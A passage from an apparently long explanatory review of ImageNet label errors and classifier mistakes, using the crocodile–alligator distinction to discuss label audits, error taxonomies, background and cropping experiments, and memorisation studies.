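The paper doesn't report what share of the labels is wrong in either crocodilian class. Luccioni and Rolnick put their annotations in an online repository, but the paper gives rates for only about a dozen classes, and neither "African crocodile" nor "American alligator" is among them. Both classes name a single species and belong to the worst group, the reptiles, where about a quarter of the labels are wrong, but the audit doesn't support applying that average to them because a few very bad classes raise it. Five of the 35 reptile classes (a lizard, a turtle and three snakes) account for 180 of the roughly 470 wrong labels, and the other 30 average about 20%. The paper also lists the ten worst classes, down to a rate of 60%. Neither crocodilian class is on that list, so the rate for each is at most 60%, a limit too loose to be of much use.

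### How the wrong animal gets in

The people who labelled ImageNet never had to choose between a crocodile and an alligator. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) describes how, for each class, paid crowd workers received a grid of results from several search engines and selected every image that contained the named object. They saw a definition and a link to Wikipedia but did not know which other classes existed, so a worker selecting images for "American alligator" had no particular reason to ask whether a few of them might be crocodiles.

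Luccioni and Rolnick think inexperience is probably the largest cause of wrong labels. A photographer can misname the animal, and a crowd worker can then approve the mistake. In the "crane" class, 22% of the images show herons and egrets, including many great egrets, which have their own class. In the "centipede" class, 60% of the labels are wrong, and most of those images show millipedes or furry caterpillars.

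Images of common species also appear under the labels of rare ones. Black-footed ferrets are scarce and active at night, so few people photograph them, and almost all the images in their class show pet ferrets indoors. Geography has a similar effect. The "goldfinch" class is meant for a bird found in Europe, Africa and Asia, but 90% of its images are wrong, and most of those show the American goldfinch. In the audit, 71% of all misidentified birds belong to species found in the United States.

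Other errors come from ambiguous class names. The kit fox is a species, but "kit" also means any young fox, and 92% of the images in that class are wrong for this reason. Just over half of the "leaf beetle" images are wrong, mostly because they show some other beetle sitting on a leaf.

Any of these causes could affect the crocodilian classes. American alligators are abundant and easy to photograph, and some people who photograph them call them crocodiles. The opposite mistake should be rarer, because far fewer Americans photograph crocodiles. If so, the errors would be one-sided, which would move a classifier's decision boundary. The paper does not report whether this happened.

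### Asking more people

Collecting more votes may not be enough to correct such labels. Tsipras and colleagues tested this on 10,000 validation images, ten from each class. For each image, they gathered about 14 possible labels from the original label and the guesses of ten models, and nine workers judged each label separately. For nearly 40% of the images, workers accepted some other label at least as often as ImageNet's. Images with several objects explain some of this, but workers sometimes accepted as many as ten labels for a single object.

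When other workers saw the candidate labels side by side and had to pick one for each object, they settled on far fewer labels. So part of the problem was the question ImageNet's creators had asked. A worker who had to choose between "crocodile" and "alligator" might look up the difference.

For some pairs of classes, such as "rifle" and "assault rifle", the workers still accepted both names for images of either class. Even so, models did well on some of these pairs, probably because the search engines had returned mostly correct images. On other pairs, no model did much better than chance at telling the two classes apart. Tsipras and colleagues suspect that the search results for those classes were mixed and that the workers could not sort them out. If they are right, the quality of the labels for two animals that most people cannot distinguish depends mainly on the search engine.

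Voting fails here because the voters make the same mistake. If nine people all take a pet ferret for a black-footed ferret, counting their votes only confirms the wrong label. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues make this argument in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (2024), after comparing several earlier attempts to correct the validation set. About 57% of the images had been reviewed by more than one of those projects, but the projects gave identical labels to only 33%.

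### Weasels, polecats and ferrets

Kisel and colleagues then hired an expert to relabel the validation images of four related classes.

| Class | Correct | What many of the other images show |
|---|---|---|
| Mink | 68% | Animals that the expert could not identify with certainty (30%) |
| Weasel | 44% | Polecats (16%), domestic ferrets (10%), minks, otters and badgers (6% each) |
| Polecat | 32% | Domestic ferrets (40%) |
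| Black-footed ferret | 2% | Domestic ferrets (80%) |

Some of these errors came from the class definitions. In American English, "weasel" can mean any member of a family that includes the other three animals. ImageNet's full name for the black-footed ferret class also contains the plain word "ferret", which is what most people call the pet. A crowd worker who approved a photo of a pet ferret for this class chose the wrong species, even though the photo matched one of the words in the name.

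Experts also have trouble telling some of these animals apart. Domestic ferrets, for example, descend from European polecats and can still interbreed with them. The expert marked an image as ambiguous if the animal was too far away or its distinguishing features were hidden. A crocodile floating with its jaw under water would be hard to identify for the same reason.

The two expert audits agree closely on the black-footed ferret but apparently not on the polecat. Kisel and colleagues confirmed only 32% of the polecat labels. An error rate of 68% would have put the polecat among the ten worst classes in Luccioni and Rolnick's audit, but it is not on that list. Luccioni and Rolnick settled ties in favour of the original label, which may account for some of the difference because it counts doubtful images as correctly labelled.

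### What a class is called

A model such as CLIP matches pictures with captions, so the name of a class affects the model's score even if every label is correct. Many of ImageNet's names make poor captions. Kisel and colleagues tried them on OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. One class of horses is called "sorrel", which is a coat colour and also a plant. The model recognised none of the horses with that caption, but 98% of them with "common sorrel horse", from a revised list of names that OpenAI made for CLIP.

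The revised list also changes "African crocodile" to "Nile crocodile" but keeps "American alligator", according to a copy that JH-C-k posted on the model-sharing site Hugging Face (*imagenet_classes.py*). "Nile crocodile" is more exact, because Africa has several species of crocodile, and it is probably also more common in captions.

Kisel and colleagues do not report how this change affects accuracy. It could affect results for the alligators too, because the model picks one caption for each image. When they changed "coffeemaker" to "coffeepot", accuracy on the "espresso machine" class rose from 50% to 72%, although that class's caption stayed the same.

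A caption that raises a model's score is not always a better name for the class. All 50 validation images in the "canoe" class show kayaks. Changing the caption to "kayak" raised OpenCLIP's accuracy on the class from 48% to 100%, but a model with that caption would misname a real canoe. Conversely, a model that can tell a pet ferret from a black-footed ferret would be correct to reject the caption "black-footed ferret" for the pets in that class, but the test would count each rejection as an error.

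### Errors in the test and errors in training

Wrong labels in a test set don't change the model, but they distort its score and can rank a worse model above a better one. Suppose a test has 50 photographs labelled "crocodile", but five of them show alligators. A classifier that identifies all 50 animals correctly scores 90%, while one that has learned the labellers' mistake and calls all 50 animals crocodiles scores 100%.

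The roughly 1,650 wrong labels in Luccioni and Rolnick's audit make up 3.3% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, so a classifier that never misnamed an animal would still lose about three percentage points of accuracy to them. Researchers often announce new records by smaller margins. Kisel and colleagues also found 797 validation images that appear in the training set with a different label. A network that has memorised the training labels gets these images wrong. Removing them raised the accuracy of one ImageNet-trained network from 85.6% to 86.5%.

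A wrong label in the training set affects what the model learns, and the test may not reveal the problem if its labels contain the same errors. ImageNet's creators built the training and test sets in nearly the same way, and Kisel and colleagues report many wrong labels in both for the weasel group. A model that has learned to call pet ferrets "black-footed ferret" would do well on a test whose labels make the same mistake, but it might fail on the wild animal.

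Experts have not checked the training set as they checked the validation set, and cost may be one reason. Luccioni and Rolnick spent nearly $10,000, or about 74 cents an image. At that price, checking the training images of the same 269 classes could cost about $260,000. The error rates they found in the validation set are only a rough guide to the training set, because the two sets sometimes differ. For example, the training images for "canoe" include many canoes, unlike the validation images. Kisel and colleagues used OpenCLIP as a cheaper check on some other training classes. It classified nearly a quarter of the training images in "tiger cat", a class meant for striped house cats, as tigers.

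In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) looked for signs that models learn a dataset's labelling habits. They collected new labels for the validation set, allowing several per image. They kept the original label if six models all agreed with it. For each of the remaining 24,889 images, five people judged the candidate labels.

Beyer and colleagues then imagined a model that picks at random from all the acceptable labels for an image. Most photographs of desktop computers also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, all of which are ImageNet classes, so this model would match the original label "desktop computer" only 29.9% of the time. Two real models matched it 71.1% of the time. The best explanation is that they had learned which of several correct labels ImageNet's creators tended to use. The researchers left fine-grained animal classes out of this comparison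 because their raters often got those wrong. The result shows that models can learn labelling habits, but not that they have learned any for crocodiles.

The new labels also help less with similar animals than with computers. The raters were not zoologists, so Beyer and colleagues counted the original label as a sixth vote for every image in an animal class. In a later check, raters could not decide whether some of the models' apparent mistakes were real, because they could not tell the classes apart. Beyer and colleagues concluded that measuring progress on such classes may require experts.

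Beyer and colleagues isolated the effect of training labels by changing the training set while keeping the test fixed. They trained a large model on nine tenths of the training images, used it to predict the labels of the remaining tenth, and repeated this until every image had a prediction. They then discarded the roughly 10% of images whose label disagreed with the prediction and trained ResNet-50 on the rest. Removing those images raised its accuracy on the new validation labels from 82.5% to 82.8% after 90 passes through the training data, and from 81.6% to 83.3% after 900 passes. The larger gain after long training makes sense if a network gradually memorises individual wrong labels.

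This method removes labels that don't fit the patterns a model has learned, so it misses mistakes that run through a whole class. If nearly all the training images labeled "black-footed ferret" show pet ferrets, the large model will learn to associate that label with pets. The method would then keep the mislabeled images and might even discard the few correct ones.

### Photographs from volunteers

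Volunteers who photograph and identify wildlife are another source of labels. Van Horn, Branson and colleagues (2015), in *Building a bird recognition app and large scale dataset with citizen scientists*, worked with birdwatchers on NABirds, a collection of almost 50,000 photographs in 555 classes of North American birds. They found that the birdwatchers identified birds more accurately than paid crowd workers. They also estimated that at least 4% of ImageNet's bird labels were wrong, which is consistent with the 7% that Luccioni and Rolnick later measured. In their experiments, classifiers trained with that many label errors still performed fairly well, but evaluating them properly required a test set that experts had checked.

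Birds are a favourable case for accurate labelling because many amateurs learn to identify them. Fewer people learn to identify crocodilians as a hobby, and a tourist's photograph from a boat may be labelled with no more expertise than the search results used to build ImageNet.

A volunteer's photograph can be hard to use even when it is labeled with the right species. *Bugs in Citizen-Science Data* (2025) proposes an automatic filter that combines simple rules with a vision-language model. The filter screens out photographs that are badly composed or that contain people or several species. In tests on similar-looking plants, image quality significantly affected the reliability of existing biodiversity models.

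These tests used the models without further training, so they show that the models do better on cleaner photographs, but not whether a model would learn more from training on them. Filtering a test set can also inflate the results. A test without distant or half-submerged crocodiles reveals little about how models would do on the photographs people actually take. A filter for image quality also doesn't catch wrong names, since a sharp, well-composed photograph of an alligator labelled "crocodile" would pass.

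Photographers have recently begun to introduce another kind of error by editing their pictures with AI tools. PetaPixel's *Scientists Warn Wildlife Photographers’ AI-Enhanced Bird Photos Could Threaten Research*, which draws on a report in the Guardian, describes a commentary in *Nature* in which the ecologist Alexander Lees warned about the problem. He gave the example of an apparent sighting of a red-winged blackbird in central Brazil, far from its usual range in North America. The bird was an epaulet oriole, a common species. The photographer had asked an AI tool to make the picture "look better", and the tool added features of the blackbird.

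Checking the label does not fix this kind of error, because the edited picture shows an animal with the features of the wrong species. An expert who saw only the edited file could reasonably approve the wrong name. The same could happen with a crocodilian if an editing tool smoothed the edge of the jaw and removed the fourth tooth, although PetaPixel mentions no such case.

Researchers have identified hundreds of fake images in the main species databases, but nobody knows how common they are. On iNaturalist, where volunteers have posted more than 610 million images, users have flagged about 1,400 for AI use, or roughly two in every million. That count excludes edits that nobody noticed, and a small change to a tooth or a wing patch is easy to miss.

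## What kinds of mistakes image classifiers make

When a classifier's answer differs from the label, either one may be wrong, so someone has to look at the photograph. In 2022, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues did this in *When does dough become a bagel?* for every apparent mistake that a leading ImageNet model made on 20,000 validation images. They dismissed 44% of these, and most of the rest were confusions between similar categories.

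### A review of 676 apparent mistakes

The model, ViT-3B, was a vision transformer with three billion weights. Before training it on ImageNet-1k, its developers trained it on JFT-3B, a much larger image collection held by Google. It matched ImageNet's original labels 89.5% of the time.

For the review, Vasudevan and colleagues used a more generous set of labels that Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues had published in 2020. Shankar's team had collected 70 models' answers for each image, and three expert reviewers had decided which were acceptable. About a fifth of the images had more than one acceptable answer. By this standard, ViT-3B scored 96.3%, with 676 apparent mistakes. In 221 of those cases, it gave an answer that none of the earlier models had given, so nobody had checked it.

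A panel of five examined all 221 cases, discussed every image on which they disagreed, and then voted. In one case, the model had answered "cab" for a yellow car with no other sign of being a taxi. The panel identified the city from a bridge in the background, found pictures of the same kind of taxi there, and accepted the answer. They accepted the model's answer or rejected the label in 140 of the 221 cases.

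After a second look at the remaining images, the total rose to 298 of the original 676. The 298 include unclear cases as well as correct answers and faulty labels. For example, the model answered "fly" for a photograph labelled "bee", and the insect was a bee-fly, which is a kind of fly.

The panel sorted the 378 remaining mistakes into four categories.

| Category | What happened | Example | Number |
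|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained | The model named a class similar to a correct one | A wall clock called a sundial | 242 (64%) |
| Fine-grained, out-of-vocabulary | The model named a class similar to something in the picture that has no ImageNet class | A chinchilla called a hamster | 54 (14%) |
| Spurious correlation | The model named something absent that the surroundings suggest, or something unlike the object | A desk with a monitor and mouse called a desktop computer | 52 (14%) |
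| Non-prototypical | An unusual member of a class looked like a member of another | A stove called a hamper | 30 (8%) |

Labeling an alligator "African crocodile" would be a fine-grained error, while labeling an American crocodile "American alligator" would be an out-of-vocabulary error.

The panel also judged how serious each mistake was. A mistake was major if a person who understood the class definitions would find it obviously wrong, as when the model called pieces of dough a jigsaw puzzle. Calling a kuvasz a Great Pyrenees, which is another large white dog, was minor. About 41% of the mistakes were major. Confusing similar classes could still be a major mistake. Vasudevan and colleagues collected 68 major mistakes that at least three of four strong models made, and 36 of them were fine-grained.

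The errors were spread across many pairs of categories, and most of the confused pairs appeared only once or twice. Better labels or more photographs for a handful of pairs, such as crocodile and alligator, would therefore remove few of the errors.

A second model, Greedy Soups, made a similar mix of errors, although many of the individual errors were different. It corrected 209 of ViT-3B's mistakes but gave 170 apparently wrong answers where ViT-3B had been right. After the panel reviewed its new answers, 249 mistakes remained. Of these, 69% were fine-grained and 36% were major.

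The review has two limitations that matter for animals. The panelists were not experts on animal species, and they relied on the validation images to decide what each class covers. In a class as badly mislabelled as the black-footed ferret, they would have learned the wrong animal from those images. They also looked only at images on which the model and the labels disagreed, so they would not have seen an alligator mislabelled "African crocodile" if the model had made the same mistake.

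### Sorting the errors of 962 models

Reviewing errors by hand is slow, and two panels may classify the same error differently. Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, wrote a program to do the sorting and applied it to 962 models. These ranged from AlexNet, an early convolutional network, to transformers trained on billions of images. The program tries the mildest explanation for each error first and stops when one fits:

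1. **Overlapping classes.** ImageNet has a class called "tusker", for any animal with tusks, as well as "African elephant". The program accepts "tusker" for a picture labelled "African elephant", but not the reverse, because a tusker may be a boar.
2. **Several objects.** It accepts any answer that the more generous labels allow.
3. **Similar classes.** The researchers put most of ImageNet's classes into 161 groups whose members an untrained person could reasonably confuse. A wrong answer from the right group is a fine-grained error. One group consists of just two classes, "African crocodile" and "American alligator".
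4. **Objects without a class.** The program finds the ten training images that are most similar to the photograph, as measured by CLIP. If any of them belongs to the same group as the model's answer, the program uses CLIP to compare the photograph with a set of related names from WordNet. If the best match is not an ImageNet class, the error is out-of-vocabulary.
5. **Unusual examples.** It checks whether the image is on the list of non-prototypical images from the 2022 review.
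6. **Objects that occur together.** It checks whether the answer and a correct label form one of 1,019 pairs that often share a picture, such as a ski mask and skis. If they do, it records a spurious correlation.

One model answered "bicycle-built-for-two" for a photograph labelled "suit". Four of the ten most similar training images belonged to the same group of vehicles as this answer. The best-matching candidate names were "safety bicycle" and other words for an ordinary bicycle. None of these is an ImageNet class, so the program recorded an out-of-vocabulary error.

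Peychev and colleagues call the errors that remain after all six steps "model failures" and treat them as the most severe. The share of model failures fell quickly as models became more accurate. For the best models, the program could explain up to 85% of the errors that remained after the first two steps.

Vasudevan and colleagues, by contrast, found no statistical evidence that stronger models fix major errors first. They had far fewer models to compare, and the two teams defined severe errors differently. The program counts every confusion of a crocodile with an alligator as minor, even in a sharp side view of the head, while a human panel could call that mistake major. The share of model failures can therefore fall even if the number of confusions that an expert would find obvious barely does.

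### Why animals differ from artefacts

Of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, 410 are organisms and 522 are artefacts, such as tools, vehicles and furniture. Fine-grained errors made up up to 88% of the errors on organisms but at most 50% of those on artefacts. Out-of-vocabulary errors and spurious correlations were more common for artefacts. In the most accurate models, spurious correlations accounted for up to 15% of the errors on artefacts.

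Peychev and colleagues suggest that photographs of artefacts are often cluttered with other objects, and that ImageNet's classes cover the organisms in its images more fully than the artefacts. The second point holds only for ImageNet's own images. Out-of-vocabulary errors could be much more common in photographs of wild crocodilians from around the world, because most crocodilian species have no ImageNet class.

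Models trained on larger image collections made fewer severe errors than other models of the same accuracy, but a larger share of their errors were fine-grained. Peychev and colleagues think these models recognise the general kind of object in harder pictures but still fail to distinguish between similar categories. For example, a model that called a distant crocodile a snake might call it an alligator after training on more data.

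This idea fits results on ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 photographs chosen because they fooled earlier models. As models improved, the number of fine-grained errors on organisms rose and then fell.

People also find organisms harder to classify than objects. Shankar's team tested trained human labellers on 1,000 ImageNet images, and Vasudevan and colleagues later rescored the best of these labellers against their own corrected labels.

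| | All classes | Organisms | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human labeller | 97.4% | 95.4% | 99.0% |
| ViT-3B | 97.8% | 97.4% | 98.1% |
| Greedy Soups | 98.6% | 98.4% | 98.8% |

On organisms, the best labeller's error rate was 4.6%, nearly three times that of Greedy Soups, while on objects the labeller was slightly ahead of both models. If organisms made up about 41% of the images, as they do of the classes, the gap on organisms amounts to only roughly a dozen photographs. The models also had the advantage of training on images that ImageNet's creators had labelled in nearly the same way as the test images. The labeller had learned ImageNet's class list, which doesn't require a zoologist's expertise, so the comparison doesn't show whether these models could match a crocodile specialist.

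### Photographs that every model got wrong

Most ImageNet classes do not look very similar to one another, so researchers also test models on collections of a single kind of thing. *Elusive Images* (Anderson, Gwilliam and colleagues, 2024) compared six methods on aircraft, cars, birds and fungi. Two were standard networks, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, and the other four were specialised methods for fine-grained recognition that built on them. The researchers trained each method five times from different random starting points, which gave 30 models for each training collection. They called a photograph "elusive" if all 30 got it wrong.

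Every collection had some elusive photographs. To test the bird models on more varied pictures, Anderson and colleagues gathered 16,876 photographs of the same 200 species from iNaturalist. More of these photographs showed small and distant birds, and more were elusive. Every species had at least one photograph that at least one model got wrong. Many of the fungus photographs were also elusive, while most car classes were easy.

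In two of the three bird collections, models did worse when the bird filled less of the frame, but most of the other collections showed no such link. Among the difficult photographs, the researchers noticed unusual poses and viewpoints, camouflage and distracting objects. Some of the elusive ones seemed to have the wrong label or to be poor examples of their class. Others had no obvious flaw, and the researchers considered these the most interesting because a model ought to be able to identify them.

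A photograph that all 30 models misclassify may still contain enough information to classify it correctly. The models learned from the same training images, so they may share a gap in that data, such as too few birds in flight. Anderson and colleagues warn against assuming that a visible oddity caused the error, and say that a proper explanation would require comparing both the easy and the hard photographs with the training set. A photograph of a crocodile with its jaw under water could be elusive because nobody could identify the animal from that picture, or because the training set had few floating crocodiles.

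### Why the type of an error does not reveal its cause

The categories in these studies mostly describe how a wrong answer relates to the right one. If a model calls an alligator a crocodile, the program records a fine-grained error whether the jaw was hidden, the training labels were wrong or the animal lay among mangroves. In the last case the model may have relied on the mangroves, a spurious cue, but the program checks for similar classes first and so never tests for a spurious correlation. Peychev and colleagues also leave out errors in which a model fails to recognize an animal because its usual surroundings are absent, as might happen with a crocodile on a lawn.

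Backgrounds could also have caused many of the fine-grained errors, so the 14% of errors that the panel attributed to spurious correlations is not an estimate of how often backgrounds mislead a model.

The panel and the program also disagreed most about this category. The program left 62 of ViT-3B's 378 errors unexplained and agreed with the panel on 73% of the rest. It matched the panel on 192 of the 242 errors that the panel classed as fine-grained, but on only 7 of the 52 that the panel attributed to spurious correlations. Peychev and colleagues re-examined the 85 errors that the two had explained differently and judged the panel's category clearly better for only 32. Many of the others had more than one reasonable explanation.

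To find the cause of an error, researchers have to change one thing and see whether the classifier's answer changes. They could put the same alligator on a different background, for example, or retrain the model without the suspect labels. Vasudevan and colleagues looked up the ten training images most similar to each misclassified photograph. These images sometimes suggested where a spurious correlation came from, but finding a suspicious example does not show that removing it would have prevented the error.

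### Measuring confusion between crocodiles and alligators

None of these results gives an error rate for crocodiles and alligators, because each either combines many classes or concerns other categories. ImageNet could supply only a rough estimate. The validation subset that Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed averages about 20 photographs per class, or 40 for the pair, and a model with a true error rate as high as 7% could get all 40 right by luck. The models in the review also date from 2022, so a count of their errors would reveal little about current ones.

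In *Fine-Grained ImageNet Classification in the Wild*, Lymperaiou, Thomas and Stamou (2023) tested existing models, without further training, on cat photographs from Google. They used about 50 results for each of nine kinds of cat and treated the search term as the correct label. Most models got more than 80% of the Siamese cats right, but none got even half of the "tiger cats". Many also mistook some Egyptian cats for Mexican hairless dogs, which have similar ears and thin, nearly hairless bodies.

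The test itself caused some of the errors. ImageNet-1k has no class for the leopard cat or the Angora cat (its "Angora" is a rabbit), so a model limited to those 1,000 classes could not have named either animal correctly. BeiT, a model with a longer list of names, called some of the "tiger cats" margays, a small wild species. The results don't show whether the model was wrong or the search had returned wild cats. Seven of the networks scored zero on every class, including the Siamese cats, more likely because of a fault in the setup than because they could not recognise cats.

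A search for "alligator" could return photographs of crocodiles, so a sound test would need a more reliable source of labels. Where a photograph was taken usually indicates which animal it shows, but a model could then tell the two apart by the landscape. The test would have to include photographs labeled by experts from southern Florida, where both animals live, or show each animal against several backgrounds.

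Such a test could also use a measure from Anderson and colleagues that takes account of a model's probabilities as well as its final answers. For every photograph of either class, they record the probability that the model gives to each of the two. This produces two distributions, P for one class and Q for the other. They then calculate how far apart the distributions are:

D(P, Q) = sum of P × ln(P/Q)

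separation = ½ × [D(P, Q) + D(Q, P)]

The models confuse two classes more when the separation between them is lower. The separation was 35.91 between the common tern and the American pipit, a small songbird, but only 0.52 between the common tern and Forster's tern.

A simplified version for crocodilians records only which animal the model gives the higher probability. If "crocodile" gets the higher probability for 90% of the crocodile photographs and 10% of the alligator photographs, the separation is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9), or about 1.76. If the shares are 60% and 40%, it falls to 0.08. Because the formula averages both directions, it does not show whether a model mistakes alligators for crocodiles more often than the reverse. A test would have to report those two error rates separately.

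The test would also need separate results for adult heads, hatchlings, floating animals and views from above, since an average would depend mainly on how many easy portraits were included. Measuring an error rate of about 5% to within two percentage points takes roughly 450 photographs, and the test would need that many of each species in each of the four categories.

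## Experiments that change what an image classifier learns from

To find out what causes a classifier's errors, researchers have changed the backgrounds, cropping or labels of its pictures and measured the effect. The main experiments of this kind date from 2015 to 2024, and most used networks that are small by current standards. None singled out crocodiles and alligators, but together they suggest how to test a classifier on the pair.

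### Swapping the background

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) cut animals and objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasted them onto other backgrounds. They grouped 370 ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as dog, bird, reptile and vehicle, and tested networks on 450 pictures from each of the nine.

Pasting leaves rough edges and traces of the old background, which could confuse a network whatever the new background shows. The researchers therefore compared pasted pictures whose backgrounds came from another photograph of the same class with ones whose backgrounds came from a random class. The table gives the results for two ResNet-50 networks that were trained differently.

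| Test picture | Trained on all of ImageNet-1k | Trained on the nine broad classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Pasted onto a background from the same class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Pasted onto a background from a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background only | 17.8% | 43.6% |

The two copies did equally well on ordinary photographs, but with random backgrounds one lost 6 points and the other 14. Across ten networks, the loss ranged from 6 to 22 points. An ordinary accuracy score is therefore a poor measure of how much a network depends on backgrounds.

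Xiao and colleagues tested two possible reasons for the difference, and neither explained much of it. The first was the amount of data. Increasing the training set from about 11,000 images to about 180,000 raised accuracy but hardly changed the amount of accuracy lost to random backgrounds. The second was the breadth of the classes. A network that has to tell lizards from one another might pay more attention to the animal than one that only has to recognise a reptile. Training on the same images with 144 narrow classes instead of nine broad ones reduced the loss from random backgrounds by only 2.3 points, to 13.3.

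Changing the pairing of objects and backgrounds worked much better. When the researchers trained a network on pictures with random backgrounds, its accuracy on such pictures rose by 17.3 points. Its accuracy on backgrounds alone was 15%, close to the 11% expected from guessing. It did somewhat worse on the original photographs, where the background is a useful clue.

A background chosen to mislead a network can cause far more errors than a random one. For 87.5% of the cut-out objects, at least one background made a network name the background's class instead of the object's. The most misleading insect background made the network answer "insect" for 52% of the objects that were not insects.

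These figures don't measure how well a network tells crocodiles from alligators, because both count as reptiles. A network that labeled every alligator a crocodile would still get a perfect score. The effect on the pair could be larger, since their bodies have fewer differences for a network to use, or smaller, since both animals live in and beside water.

### Tying birds to scenery

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, controlled the backgrounds in both training and testing. They cut birds out of photographs and sorted them into landbirds and waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards. They pasted the birds onto pictures of either water (oceans and lakes) or forests to make a dataset called Waterbirds, which researchers still use.

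In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so there are enough pictures to measure accuracy separately for all four combinations of bird and background.

The researchers started with a ResNet-50 that already had general training and trained it further on Waterbirds. They compared ordinary training, which minimises the average loss, with group DRO, which minimises the loss on whichever combination has the highest loss. They also tried to stop the network from fitting every training picture, either by strongly penalising large weights or by ending training early.

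| | Ordinary training: average | Ordinary training: worst combination | Group DRO: average | Group DRO: worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Early end to training | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |

The averages weight each combination of bird and background by its share of the training set, so waterbirds on land make up only about 1.2% of the average. A network could misclassify all of them and still score nearly 99%.

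With standard settings, ordinary training reached 100% accuracy on the training pictures, including the 56 waterbirds on land. The network labelled those 56 correctly but had not learned enough about waterbirds to recognise new ones in a forest. After a short training run, it was right on only 7% of the training pictures in its worst combination, which fits the theory that networks pick up easy cues first. However, scenery may not be the only reason for such errors. Waterbirds make up less than a quarter of the training set, which could also bias the network towards "landbird" when it is unsure.

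Group DRO did much better with the same pictures, which shows that the pictures contained enough information to reduce the errors. But the method requires someone to record the background of every training picture. For crocodilians, this would mean noting whether each animal lies among mangroves, on a lawn or in a zoo enclosure. The method would not help with a cue that nobody had thought to record.

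Researchers are looking for methods that need less work by hand. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) describes a program that learns to separate birds from backgrounds using only 287 hand-marked pictures, then does so for the whole training set. The paper also uses pictures of four dog breeds, and telling these breeds apart is more like telling crocodiles from alligators. In one version of the dog dataset, nine in ten training pictures of a breed have the same type of background, and the pairing of breeds with backgrounds changes in the test set.

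Balancing the backgrounds may not be enough if the animals vary. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the rare combination of bird and background in the Waterbirds dataset. Most existing methods then became noticeably less accurate on their worst combination, while the paper's own method, designed for such changes, remained robust. By analogy, a classifier that has learned to recognise adult crocodiles on lawns could still fail on hatchlings there.

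### Cropping the training pictures

Most image classifiers rarely train on whole photographs. Each time the training program uses a photograph, it cuts out a random rectangle and resizes it, so the animal appears at many sizes and positions. This is a form of data augmentation, which means altering training pictures to add variety. With the usual settings, the rectangle may cover as little as 8% of the photograph.

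Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with different minimum crop sizes. They trained ten copies at each setting, all on the same photographs and for the same length of time. Lowering the minimum from 60% to 8% raised average accuracy from 74.7% to 76.8%, but accuracy on the 50 classes that strong cropping hurt most fell from 59.1% to 53.9%.

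In many cases, strong cropping made the network more likely to predict one of two similar classes. With the strongest cropping, the share of mailbags it labelled as purses was 12.8 percentage points higher than at the cropping strength where this mistake was rarest, while it labelled purses as mailbags slightly less often. Kirichenko and colleagues attribute this to overlap between the cropped pictures. If a crop from a photograph labelled "car" contains only a wheel, the network learns to label wheels as "car".

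The same could happen with crocodilians. A crop showing only a patch of a crocodile's scaly back may look almost identical to one from an alligator photograph. Training then pushes the network towards "crocodile" for one and "alligator" for the other, and a small imbalance in the data could decide which label it predicts for such crops. A crop labelled "alligator" may also contain only water, which would strengthen the link between the scenery and the label. Kirichenko and colleagues cite earlier studies in which random cropping increased a network's reliance on spurious cues.

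About 53% of the confusions examined were between similar categories, such as frying pans and woks, and 10% were between unrelated things, such as bath towels and pillows. The count excludes animals because so many of ImageNet's animal labels are wrong, so it doesn't show whether cropping affects how classifiers label crocodiles and alligators.

Faulty labels also made the harm look greater than it was. When the researchers used Beyer and colleagues' corrected labels, the drop in accuracy on the 50 worst-hit classes shrank from about 5 points to 1. Strong cropping lowered accuracy on "barn spider" from 63% to 47% under the original labels, but under the corrected labels, which are less reliable for animals, accuracy on that class was highest with the strongest cropping.

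Kirichenko and colleagues tried leaving the images in the harmed classes uncropped, as other researchers had done, but accuracy on the 50 classes fell further, to 43.0%. They had more success when they cropped less in the classes that the network mistook these for. Doing this for 50 such classes raised accuracy on the classes that cropping had hurt most from 53.9% to 56.3% and lowered the overall average by only 0.1 points. If strong cropping made a network call alligators crocodiles, for example, this method would crop the crocodile photographs less.

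### Removing memorised photographs

Feldman theorised that a network has to memorise single examples of rare kinds, such as the only photograph of a hatchling in a researcher's hand. Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested this in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* by finding the memorised photographs and training without them.

The researchers estimated memorisation by training 2,000 copies of ResNet-50, each on a random 70% of ImageNet's training set. Measuring it exactly would have required retraining the network at least once for every photograph. For any photograph, about 1,400 copies had trained on it and about 600 had not. Its memorisation score is the difference between the two groups' accuracy on that photograph.

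About 32% of the photographs had a memorisation score of 0.3 or more. Training without them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by about 2.6. The difference is small but notable, because the memorised photographs included mislabelled and unrecognisable ones, and one might expect removing those to improve accuracy.

This seems to conflict with the experiment in which Beyer and colleagues improved accuracy by discarding the roughly 10% of training images whose labels a model failed to predict. Both teams removed images whose labels were hard to predict from the rest of the data, but Beyer and colleagues removed far fewer, used a larger model to choose them and measured accuracy with corrected labels. Perhaps the least predictable tenth consists largely of errors, while the next fifth contains many unusual but correctly labelled photographs.

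Feldman and Zhang also looked for individual training pictures that helped a classifier label individual test pictures correctly, both in ImageNet and in CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes. In CIFAR-100 they found 1,015 such pairs of training and test pictures, involving 888 of the 10,000 test pictures. Most of those 888 depended strongly on just one training picture.

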